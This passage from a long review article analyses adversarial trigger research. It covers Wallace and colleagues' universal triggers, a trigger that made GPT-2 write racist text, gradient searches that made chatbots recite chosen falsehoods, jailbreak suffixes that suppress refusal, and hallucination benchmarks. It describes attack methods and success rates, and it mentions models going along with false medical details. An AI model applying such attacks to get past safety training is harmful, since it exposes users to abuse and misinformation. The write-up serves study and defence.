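In the other direction, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Arockiaraj and colleagues list "comedy" among the three most frequent words in the dataset's positive reviews, after removing very common words. Blutarsky is a character in the film comedy *Animal House*. The classifier may have learned to associate such words with praise, but Wallace and colleagues did not analyse their sentiment triggers for such associations.

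They also attacked a stronger classifier built on ELMo, whose embedding for a word depends on the surrounding text. Because ELMo has no fixed list of word embeddings to search, they searched for characters instead. One made-up four-character word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and another cut accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

Behjati and colleagues also published a universal attack on text classifiers in 2019, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021). People could easily spot the triggers from this early work. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced triggers that read more like English.

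### Sentence pairs

The strongest results came from natural language inference, in which a model classifies how a second sentence relates to a first. If the first is "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" follows (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" can't be true (contradiction).

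Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence. They used gradients from two models to choose the word and kept a third model for testing only. With "nobody" added, one of the first two models labelled 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions, up from 1.96% without it. "Championship" made the same model label 98.40% of them neutral.

Depending on the model, the five best triggers for each label lowered accuracy by an average of 89 to 90 percentage points on entailment examples and 64 to 81 points on neutral ones, but only 8 to 19 points on contradictions.

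Some of these changes may not be clear errors. "Nobody there are animals outdoors" is ungrammatical, but a reader might take it as a denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable label. The word "sad", another of the triggers, adds something the first sentence doesn't support, which is roughly what "neutral" means. A model that reacts this way to almost every example is harder to defend. Wallace and colleagues did not report asking people to label the altered sentences.

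A good explanation for the models' sensitivity to these words is the way their dataset, SNLI, was built. Researchers showed people a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that the writers had used shortcuts. For contradictions, they often added a negation or said that someone was sleeping, and for neutral sentences, they often added a purpose or a detail such as "tall" or "sad". A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence could guess the label correctly 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. These accidental clues are called dataset artefacts.

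Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly a word signals a label with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log[p(word, label) / (p(word)·p(label))]. If a third of all sentences were contradictions, but 90% of the sentences containing "nobody" were, the ratio would be 2.7 and the PMI, using the natural logarithm, would be about 1. A PMI of 0 would mean that the label is equally likely with or without the word.

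When Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in the dataset by PMI, "nobody" came first for contradiction. Of the ten trigger words they listed for each target label, all ten for contradiction and eight for neutral were above the 97th percentile. The match was weaker for entailment, where only four were above that level and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile. Triggers aimed at entailment also worked poorly.

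Wallace and colleagues then chose words by their PMI and used them as triggers. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment examples to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker could have found effective triggers by counting words in the dataset, without access to any model. This is stronger evidence for the artefact explanation than the ranking alone, because the artefacts were enough to cause the errors.

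It also fits the results of Arockiaraj and colleagues, who found by random search that the word "sisters" reduced accuracy on entailment examples to 0.6%. An attacker looking for a one-word trigger could try the whole vocabulary, so these attacks succeed more because the models are weak than because the search is good.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that entailment was hard to provoke because models associate entailment with a second sentence that shares many words with the first sentence. A fixed word can't increase that overlap for every pair. They did not test this explanation.

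### Reading comprehension

In the next task, a model reads a paragraph from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, and answers by selecting a phrase from the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each of four kinds of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and surrounded it with words found by the search. They put this text in front of every paragraph and counted a success only if the model selected exactly the false answer.

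The table shows the attack success rates on the model used to build the triggers, an early question-answering network called BiDAF. "Answer alone" means the researchers inserted the false answer without the surrounding words. For the last column, they put a different false answer into the finished trigger.

| Question type | Questions | Answer alone | Full trigger | Trigger with a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
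| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% | 40.8% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 45.3% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

The surrounding words clearly helped, though less for "when" questions, where the date alone often worked. An attacker could keep those words and replace the false answer with another of the same type, usually without making the attack less effective.

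The abstract gives a much higher figure, with triggers causing 72% of "why" questions to receive the chosen answer, a phrase about killing Americans. That figure comes from a different model, which used ELMo embeddings. Wallace and colleagues removed words and punctuation from the trigger built on BiDAF to find the version that worked best on the ELMo model. The shortened trigger succeeded on 113 of the 155 questions (72.9%). The full trigger had succeeded on 49.7% with the ELMo model and 31.6% with BiDAF.

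The 72.9% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Wallace and colleagues chose the best of several shortened versions and don't mention testing it on a separate set of questions. It also isn't typical, since the best shortened trigger for "who" questions succeeded only 9.5% of the time on the same model.

To find out why the triggers worked, Wallace and colleagues looked for artefacts like those in SNLI by calculating which words tend to appear within four tokens of the correct answer to each kind of question. "Because" ranked first for "why" questions and was part of that trigger. But "how", part of a trigger for "who" questions, never appeared that close to a correct answer. They also built triggers from the highest-ranking words, keeping the best of 20 attempts for each question type. This method had been enough to break the inference models, but it did not break BiDAF. The best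 trigger for "who" questions succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the target answer alone. The best triggers for "when" and "where" questions did only slightly better than the target answer alone, and the one for "why" questions never succeeded.

Their second explanation was that the model picks a phrase of the type the question word calls for and makes too little use of the rest of the question. They cut every question down to its first word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". BiDAF then gave the trigger's answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. With full questions, the triggers' success rates were below 50%, so the model made some use of the other words.

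Word order also mattered, but more for some triggers than for others. These tests used a second set of triggers, built on two copies of BiDAF. Shuffling the words that surrounded the false answer cut the average success rate for "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%, and the best of ten shuffles reached only 6.5%. For "who" questions, the average fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%. Moving the trigger to the end of the paragraph raised the rate for "why" questions to 37.4% but cut the rate for "when" questions from 39.4% to 13.9%. Matching the answer type therefore explains only part of the triggers' success, since shuffled or moved triggers still contained an answer of the right type.

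### Racist text from GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce racist statements. They targeted a kind of content because GPT-2 writes free text, so there is no fixed list of labels or phrases to aim for. A good language model also continues whatever the user has written, so it is unrealistic to expect the same sentence every time.

Their loss adds up log(1 − p) over the tokens of each target statement, where p is the probability GPT-2 gives that token after the trigger, the user's text and the statement's earlier tokens. It falls as the statements become more likely. They first used racist tweets as targets and other tweets in place of users' text. They later found that 30 racist statements they wrote themselves worked about as well as targets, even with no user text in the search.

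The researchers used the smallest public version of GPT-2, which had 117 million weights. The search produced a six-token trigger, a jumble of capitals and run-together words that ends with the name of a racial group. To test it, they had the model write 100 passages after the trigger and labelled them by hand. They judged that 63 contained explicitly racist statements, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the group's name.

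The comparison shows that the name alone did not cause the effect. With 100 passages in each group, chance could shift the 63% figure by about 10 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues also report that GPT-2 still wrote extremely offensive text when they replaced the group's name with another group's, but they don't say how often.

The trigger also worked on a larger version of GPT-2, with 345 million weights, that was not used in the search. Of 100 passages from this model, 58 were explicitly racist. The difference from the smaller model's 63 could easily be chance, but the larger model's racist text was more fluent.

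These counts have several weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues judged the passages themselves and acknowledge that such judgments are highly subjective. They mention no independent raters and report no measure of agreement. Their four categories for the smaller model also add up to 110% instead of 100%: 63% racist, 20% about race but not racist, 25% offensive in other ways and 2% neither. At least one figure must be wrong, but even if the whole error were in the first, the racist share would be 53%, still far above 2%. The categories for the larger model add up correctly.

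A bigger gap concerns whether the GPT-2 trigger is universal. GPT-2 wrote the 100 passages after the trigger alone, with no text from a user. Wallace and colleagues print a few examples in which GPT-2 wrote racist text after the trigger and a harmless phrase, and they invited readers to try their own phrases in an online demonstration. But they give no success rate across a set of user inputs, though they do for the other tasks. The counts therefore show that the trigger worked as a prompt, but not how reliably it worked when attached to other text.

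Wallace and colleagues also don't explain why the GPT-2 trigger worked. They analyze only the triggers for sentence pairs and reading comprehension, which they could compare with labels and correct answers in the training data. GPT-2's training text has no such labels, and they describe its triggers as nonsensical. Later research examined why a meaningless sequence should lead to racist text and how well triggers carry over to other models.

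Pamela Mishkin, who worked on triggers in an OpenAI training programme, reports in *universal adversarial triggers* (2020) that the original results held up on all four tasks. She also found that triggers built to produce hateful text about one group often produced it about others, which suggests that they push the model towards abuse in general and not just towards the targets used in the search. Her summary gives no figures, so this support is modest.

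These models were all small and had no safety training, so the 63% rate is weak evidence of how often a similar search would succeed against a chatbot trained to avoid such text.

Mishkin also doubted that triggers were a practical way to spread hate speech, because there are easier ways to write and distribute it. She thought they were more useful for testing models, since adding six tokens to harmless text shouldn't turn the continuation into abuse.

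## Can false statements be provoked in the same way?

Gradient searches have also made models state falsehoods, but the results are harder to interpret than GPT-2's racist text. Triggers meant to promote a flat Earth made GPT-2 write about the Earth's shape but didn't reliably make it claim that the Earth is flat. Later attacks made two small chatbots repeat falsehoods that the researchers had chosen, mostly on questions the chatbots had previously answered correctly. Ordinary questions that assume something false can also produce false answers, even from much stronger models, and they require no search.

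### Triggers for and against four claims

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, used Wallace and colleagues' search on the same small version of GPT-2. They tested whether triggers could control both the topic of a text and the side it took, using four claims: the Earth is flat, vaccines are safe, humans are changing the climate, and PizzaGate (a debunked conspiracy theory) is real.

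For each claim, they prepared one set of target sentences supporting it, such as "the world looks flat so it is flat", one set opposing it, and one mixing the two. They built 50 triggers for each of the 12 sets, and GPT-2 wrote 20 passages after each trigger, or 12,000 in all. The table gives the average success of the 50 triggers, with the best trigger's success in brackets.

| Claim | Supporting targets | Mixed targets | Opposing targets |
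|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | 0.17 (0.75) | 0.19 (0.70) | 0.06 (0.55) |
| Vaccines are safe | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.83 (1.00) | 0.85 (1.00) |
| Humans are changing the climate | 0.85 (1.00) | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.73 (1.00) |
| PizzaGate is real | 0.17 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.95) | 0.39 (0.90) |

With supporting targets for a flat Earth, a typical trigger succeeded in about 3 of its 20 passages, and the best one succeeded in 15. The average shows what a single run of the search is likely to produce, but the best result matters more to an attacker, who can build 50 triggers and keep the best one.

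Luck alone can't explain the best result, because a trigger with a true success rate of 17% would almost never succeed 15 times out of 20. But 20 passages are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Picking the highest of 50 scores also favours lucky ones, and Heidenreich and Williams do not report retesting that trigger.

The paper counts any passage about the right topic as a success. One of the passages it prints to illustrate a successful flat-Earth trigger explains why the Earth is spherical. The paper describes its results as in line with the 63–98% that Wallace and colleagues found, but the 63% counted only explicitly racist statements, a much stricter measure.

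Heidenreich and Williams also labelled the on-topic passages as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. Triggers had much less control over stance than over topic. Text about vaccines tended to oppose them, and text about the climate tended to accept human influence, whichever side the target sentences took. One trigger built from targets denying human influence was better at producing text accepting it than any trigger built for that purpose. For the flat Earth and PizzaGate, the targets shifted the average stance in the intended direction, but so few passages had the intended effect that Heidenreich and Williams drew no broad conclusion.

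A likely reason is that sentences for and against a claim share much of their vocabulary. A trigger can lower the loss by making "Earth" and "flat" more probable without determining whether "not" comes between them. The tendency to oppose vaccines may have come more from GPT-2's training text than from the triggers. Heidenreich and Williams report no comparison with a plain opening such as "Vaccines are", which might have produced as much false text.

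*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) retested one of the earlier flat-Earth triggers and tried a new one meant to produce anti-vaccination text. Neither worked consistently, and some of the resulting text rejected the flat-Earth theory or supported vaccination.

### Making a chatbot recite a chosen falsehood

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) attacked two open chatbots with about 7 billion weights each, Vicuna-7B and Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat. They argue that hallucinations "may be another view of adversarial examples".

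Researchers collected general-knowledge questions, had a model answer them, and checked that the answers were right. They then changed the subject, verb or object of each answer to make it false. One altered answer named the businessman Barry Diller as the founder of Apple. A program then searched for a prompt that made the false answer as probable as possible, using the same kind of gradient estimate as the search for universal triggers.

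In one version of the attack, the program started with the real question and replaced a limited number of tokens. In the other, it started with 20 random tokens and could replace them all, so the prompt usually looked like gibberish. Each prompt was built for one false answer, so none was a universal trigger. For each question, the program tested up to about 131,000 altered versions or about a million strings of gibberish, stopping as soon as one worked.

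| Attack | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Altered question | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| Gibberish | 80.77% | 30.77% |

Yao and colleagues probably used 26 questions. They don't state the number, but every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/26, and their examples of altered questions for Vicuna fill 26 rows, one of which repeats a question about the author of the Narnia books. The success counts were therefore probably 24 and 21 for Vicuna, and 14 and 8 for LLaMA2. With so few questions, the true rate behind 8 out of 26 could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

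Longer gibberish prompts worked better on LLaMA2. They succeeded on 6 of 26 questions (23.08%) with 10 tokens, 8 (30.77%) with 20 and 17 (65.38%) with 30. A longer prompt gives the program more tokens to adjust.

People judged whether each reply matched the intended falsehood. The appendix lists 14 replies from LLaMA2 to altered questions, exactly the number of successes that 53.85% implies, and four of them are doubtful:

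- In two replies, the model stated the falsehood and then corrected it. It named Charles Dickens as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, for example, and then wrote that the author was Shakespeare.
- One question asked what divides the Northern and Southern Hemispheres. LLaMA2 had already got the unaltered question wrong, so the attack did not overturn a correct answer.
- One reply gave 2001 as the start of the new millennium, which is correct by the strict count.

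Without those four, the rate would be 10 out of 26, or 38%.

Many of the prompts also contained a hint of the false answer. The program put "Barry" into the question about Apple, "NY" into one about the capital of the United States, and the beginning of "Napoleon" into one about Abraham Lincoln. Yao and colleagues noticed that some of the replacement tokens were related in meaning to the target, so the attack works partly by suggesting the answer.

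This weakens the comparison with adversarial images, where a person still sees the original object. Yao and colleagues limited how many tokens the program could replace but did not measure whether the question kept its meaning. Someone who read a garbled question about a capital city with "NY" in the middle might also answer "New York".

### What the theorem proves

Yao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. In their simplified version, the output at position i is

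o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V e_j

where:

- e_j is the embedding of the token at position j.
- W_V is a grid of learned numbers that transforms each embedding.
- A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The weights for each position are positive and add up to 1.

The output is therefore a weighted average of the transformed embeddings. The theorem states that suitable changes to the embeddings can produce any output, and Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can get any response from a model.

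To prove it, they pick a target token with embedding e_t and add e_t − e_j to each input embedding e_j, so that every input embedding equals e_t. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the output is W_V e_t, the transformed embedding of the target.

Suppose W_V leaves embeddings unchanged and the prompt has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The output is the weighted average, (0.9, 0.7). An attacker who wants (3, −1) can follow the proof and replace all three embeddings with (3, −1). The output is then (3, −1) whatever the weights, because all the embeddings being averaged are the same.

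The algebra is correct, but it has little bearing on real prompts. If the target token is "London", the altered prompt is only the word "London" repeated. This replaces the user's entire question, whereas an adversarial example is supposed to keep the original input recognisable. The construction also gives the same output at every position, so it can't by itself produce a sentence made of different words. And a real model passes the output of one attention block through many further layers before it assigns probabilities to tokens.

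The theorem also applies equally to true and false answers, because the same proof works for "Paris" and "London". It therefore can't explain why models make false statements more often on some questions than on others, which the statistical theory of Kalai and colleagues explains by linking errors to rare facts.

Yao and colleagues found better evidence that models are easy to steer when they freely adjusted Vicuna-7B's input embeddings and got it to output 99.86% of the roughly 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Most of those embeddings would not match any real token, though, so the attacks with real tokens are more relevant.

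### Recitation and ignorance

Reciting a falsehood that someone else has chosen is different from making a mistake through ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai without anyone steering it towards those dates. Vicuna had already named Steve Jobs as the founder of Apple, and it named Barry Diller only after a program searched for a prompt that would produce that answer. The same program could presumably have found gibberish that made Vicuna answer "Steve Jobs", but that answer would not be evidence of knowledge.

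LLaMA2's corrections fit this objection, since the model could still name the right author after giving the wrong one. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that such attacks often reflect adversarial or unrealistic use.

Ignorance and misleading prompts often work together. A model may give the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, and a misleading prompt can then make the wrong answer more probable. Some evidence for this comes from the same 2026 paper, which tested three models that read images as well as text. The researchers kept only images whose objects a model had counted correctly. They then asked it to describe more objects than the image contained, such as four waterlilies when there were three.

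With two to four objects in the image, the models went along with the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases. With more than four, the figure approached 80–90%. The models were also less confident in their original counts when there were more objects. Across individual images, the correlation between the models' initial probabilities and their tendency to follow the prompt was 0.37 for one model, 0.46 for another and 0.10 for the third, so confidence explains at most part of the effect.

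Much of the rest seems to come from copying the number in the prompt. The researchers disabled three to ten attention heads, small components that move information between tokens. The share of replies that repeated the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share with the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. The models could count the objects, but a few attention heads copied the prompt's number into the reply.

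This reply is convincing for prompts that contain a false assumption, but less so for Yao and colleagues' attacks, because the researchers do not report whether falsehoods were easier to provoke on questions where the model was already unsure. They could have checked by comparing the model's initial confidence with the number of search rounds needed to provoke each falsehood.

### Requests that combine unrelated ideas

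A plain-language prompt can provoke a bad answer without gradients or access to a model's weights. Sato (2025), in *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, asked six models how to develop a scientific method of prediction by fusing the periodic table with tarot cards. A control prompt mentioned both subjects but asked only for their similarities and differences. OpenAI's o3 rated the replies from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 (pure hallucination or speculation).

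Replies to the fusion request scored significantly higher than replies to the control. DeepSeek's model matched tarot cards to elements, such as the Fool to hydrogen, and one of its replies scored 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies included the objection that science does not recognise how tarot is supposed to work, and they scored about 2 or 3. A prompt to combine non-repeating tile patterns with traditional crafts scored lower than the control, so combining two subjects was not enough to raise the scores.

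These scores are weak evidence of hallucination in the sense of a falsehood stated as fact. The prompt asked for an invented system, so linking the Fool to hydrogen is false only if the model presents the link as a discovery. The control asked for analysis instead of a new method, so the difference in scores may come from the task rather than from combining mismatched subjects.

The sample was also small. Sato collected three replies per model to the fusion prompt, had o3 rate each one five times, and treated each model's 15 ratings as separate observations. Rating the same reply repeatedly shows how consistent the rater is, but it doesn't make up for having few replies. o3 was also one of the six models tested, so it rated its own replies.

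### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) ran a much larger test with a clearer standard. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make plausible new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" from "nuclear chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411 invented concepts.

They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply by whether the model had abstained, and any other reply counted as a hallucination. In a check on 120 replies, Gemini's labels agreed with those of the human raters at least as well as the raters' labels agreed with one another.

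On average, six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. So in at least 17% of cases, a model explained a concept that it did not accept as real when asked directly. The question "What does this mean?" implies that the concept has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did.

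The averages combine models with very different rates. Across all the questions, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%. Some of the models that did best also abstained more often on common, real concepts, so part of their success came from general caution.

Newer and more specialised models did not always do better. On a subset of invented technical terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash hallucinated 41.6% of the time when asked what a term meant and 6.3% when asked whether it existed. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 33.2% and 3.3% of the time. The newer model did better than the older one on some other questions, such as the dates of invented events. SaulLM-7B, a model specialised in law, hallucinated on 89.7% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the general model it was built from.

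The measure has errors in both directions. A doctor could reasonably take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, but a model that confidently explained it that way would probably count as hallucinating. Jung and Gonen also read 64 replies that the judge had classed as abstentions and found false information about related subjects in 11 of them. A web search suggested that 4.6% of the checked concepts might exist, but removing those did not change the findings.

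PHANTOMBENCH answers the objection about recitation better than the gradient attacks do. Nobody chose the false definitions in advance, and the models had no correct definition to recall. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with those on rare real concepts (0.78) than with those on common ones (0.31). The test therefore probably reflects how models handle some questions that people really ask, although Jung and Gonen note that chatbots often avoid the error when they can search the web.

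### A made-up detail in a patient's case

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to a false detail in otherwise normal medical information. According to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, the researchers wrote 300 queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

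Omar and colleagues report that the rate ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and several ways of prompting them. Averaged over the models, it fell from 66% to 44% when they added a short warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o had the best results, at 53% without the warning and 23% with it. Lowering the temperature did not significantly reduce the rate.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that the newer GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4o by default, adopting or elaborating on the invented detail in 65% of runs. A warning reduced this to 7.67%, a much larger improvement than GPT-4o had shown.

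The warning gave GPT-5 no new medical facts, yet the model stopped making most of the errors, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a similar pattern, in which models complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information to challenge them. Another possible explanation is that a warned model might question every unusual detail, including real ones. Only a test with unaltered cases could show whether it did.

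The invented details were deliberate, but a doctor could introduce one by accident, for example by mistyping the name of a test. Omar says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false details can mislead chatbots whether they are intentional or accidental. The cases were also fictional, but for a study published in February 2026, a team including some of the same researchers took real hospital discharge summaries and added one fabricated recommendation to each. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the team analysed more than a million prompts across nine models and found that models can repeat false claims in this setting too.

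### How the studies count success

The success rates in these studies can't be ranked against one another, because they measure different things.

| Study | How the researchers provoked the model | Models | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidenreich and Williams | A trigger found by gradient search | The smallest GPT-2 | Text on the chosen topic |
| Yao and colleagues | A separate prompt for each falsehood, found by gradient search | Vicuna-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat | A reply that people judged to match the chosen falsehood |
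| Sato | A request to fuse unrelated subjects | Six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | No cut-off, only a score from 0 to 10 |
| Jung and Gonen | A question about an invented concept | 23 models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash | Any reply that did not abstain |
| Omar and colleagues | An invented detail in a medical case | Six models, including GPT-4o, and later GPT-5 | A reply that elaborated on the detail |

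Suppose someone asks about an invented disease and a model replies, "I don't know this term, but it may refer to a kind of skin inflammation." Jung and Gonen would count that as an abstention. Heidenreich and Williams' measure would count it as a successful attack, because it is about the right topic. Omar and colleagues' criterion leaves more room for judgment, since the reply expresses doubt but also offers a meaning.

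Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Over Time*, tested whether models could recognize false statements rather than whether they would write them. They gave models a correct answer and a hallucinated one and asked them to pick the correct one. A later version of GPT-3.5 did worse on this test than an earlier one, even though it was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Making a model better at resisting harmful requests therefore doesn't guarantee progress against false statements.

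Counting errors also gives trivial and dangerous ones the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They counted the errors and sorted them by severity, because a dentist who acts on an invented treatment protocol could harm a patient more directly than one who reads an invented citation.

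## Why do triggers work, and do they carry over to other models?

Some triggers work because the model learned from its training data to link certain words with certain labels. Others are gibberish, and researchers only partly understand why they work. A successful trigger seems to move the model's internal state towards the one that goes with the unwanted output, but it is less clear why meaningless words do this. Triggers sometimes carry over to other models, though less reliably than early results suggested. In 2026, testers could still cheaply get past the safeguards of some leading chatbots, but two others withstood every attack in the same test.

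### Shortcuts in the training data

Wallace and colleagues could find triggers such as "nobody" for sentence-pair tasks just by counting words in the SNLI dataset. Counting words did not produce good triggers for reading comprehension, and word counts can't easily explain GPT-2's racist trigger. A racial group's name rarely led to racist text on its own, even though it may often appear near abuse on the web.

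### Position in the model's internal space

The lists of numbers inside a language model can be pictured as points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues suggest that a trigger lands in the same region as the text its makers wanted the model to produce. The model would then continue a gibberish trigger as if it were, for example, racist text.

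They first confirmed that triggers work on two other models. DistilBERT, a small model, classified film reviews, and its accuracy on positive ones fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with a trigger of length five and to 0.4% with one of length ten. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% and 1.6% with triggers of the same lengths. OPT-350M, a text generator from Meta, wrote racist text after the trigger that Wallace and colleagues had built for GPT-2, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened. These results don't explain why triggers work.

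The researchers also examined the models' attention weights. They had expected the trigger's tokens to receive an unusually large share of attention, but found no clear evidence of this in DistilBERT. In OPT-350M, the trigger's last token, the group's name, gave much of its attention to itself.

Altering the racist trigger was more informative. Removing its tokens one by one made racist output rarer. The trigger's four words can be arranged in 24 orders, six of which produced coherent racist text. The group's name comes last in six of the 24 orders, and five of those produced such text, compared with one of the other 18.

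The researchers tried 100 random English words in place of the name, and only five led to problematic text. But the names of other groups and nationalities consistently led to offensive text, even though the trigger's target sentences did not mention the nationalities. The gibberish seems to make the text hostile, and the last word seems to determine whom the hostility is aimed at, but this evidence comes from a single trigger.

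The evidence about position comes from the smallest GPT-2, not from DistilBERT or OPT-350M. Subhash and colleagues compared variants of the racist trigger with nine other groups of sentences, including its target sentences, other racist text, positive statements about racial and religious groups, and sentences about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the 768-number vectors that GPT-2's final layer produces for the tokens, then used the program UMAP to reduce the averages to fewer dimensions. The triggers were close to the target sentences and the other racist text, and away from the remaining groups. This held for several distance measures and for anywhere from 3 to 250 dimensions.

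The researchers advise caution because UMAP can distort distances. The comparison also lacked an obvious control, gibberish that ends with the same group's name but does not produce racist text. Only one of the reordered triggers qualifies, so the researchers would have had to make more. More fundamentally, the model prepares its prediction in the final layer, so any prompt likely to produce racist text should resemble racist text there. The resemblance may therefore be a result of the trigger working more than the reason it works.

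Triggers about a flat Earth and against vaccination were also close to their target sentences, but they were close to sentences arguing the opposite too. This fits the mixed text that GPT-2 wrote after them.

### Interpretability research on safety-trained models

Later studies looked inside models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied suffixes, which are triggers placed after a request. They used four small models, 100 harmful requests and 10,000 suffixes per model.

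The analysis relies on a "refusal direction", the model's average internal state after harmful requests minus its average state after harmless ones. Earlier research found that adding this direction to a model's state makes it refuse even harmless requests. If v is the refusal direction, a is the state after a request, and a′ is the state after the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is a·v − a′·v. For example, if v is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the state from (4, 1) to (1, 3), the push is 4 − 1 = 3, and the state also moves 2 at right angles to v.

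A stronger push was associated with a higher chance of success in all four models. When Ball and colleagues analyzed the push alone, a one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 in Llama 3.2 and about 35 in Llama 2. Sideways movement mattered less. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix built for one would work on the other.

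*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the suffixes' effect to the last few tokens before the reply begins. At that point, the suffix dominates the model's attention and the user's request loses influence. This dominance was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests. Suppressing it weakened the attacks, which suggests that it helps them succeed.

Both studies support a version of the geometric account, with better evidence than the GPT-2 experiment. However, they explain how a suffix stops a model from refusing, and the 2019 GPT-2 had no safety training, so it had never learned to refuse.

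### Patterns that are real but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. In their account, image classifiers use any pattern that helps predict the label, including ones too faint for people to see. These patterns are real, because they also hold for new images, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

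Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from the image x:

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image.

Suppose a feature for the shape of an animal's ears averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. At 0.7, it still points to the right label. A feature for fine texture averages 0.5, but the attacker can lower it by 0.9, to −0.4, where it points to the wrong label. The texture feature is therefore useful but non-robust.

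To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, so that an ordinary classifier mistook each one for a chosen class. They then relabelled each photograph as that class, so one that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "ship". They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had chosen the new labels at random, and 43.7% right when they had always given photographs of one class the same wrong label, such as "ship" for every dog. Guessing would get 10% right, and a classifier trained on the original photographs and labels got 95.3%. The new classifier must have learned mostly from changes that people can't see.

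This would also explain transfer, because models trained on similar data should learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered photographs. The kinds that learned the most from these photographs were also the most vulnerable to attacks built on the original classifier.

Critics questioned how much of the result came from fragile features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) calculated that faint robust cues left in the altered images could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace, the first author of the original trigger paper, showed that a model can learn the real task from a completely mislabelled dataset even when the images are unaltered.

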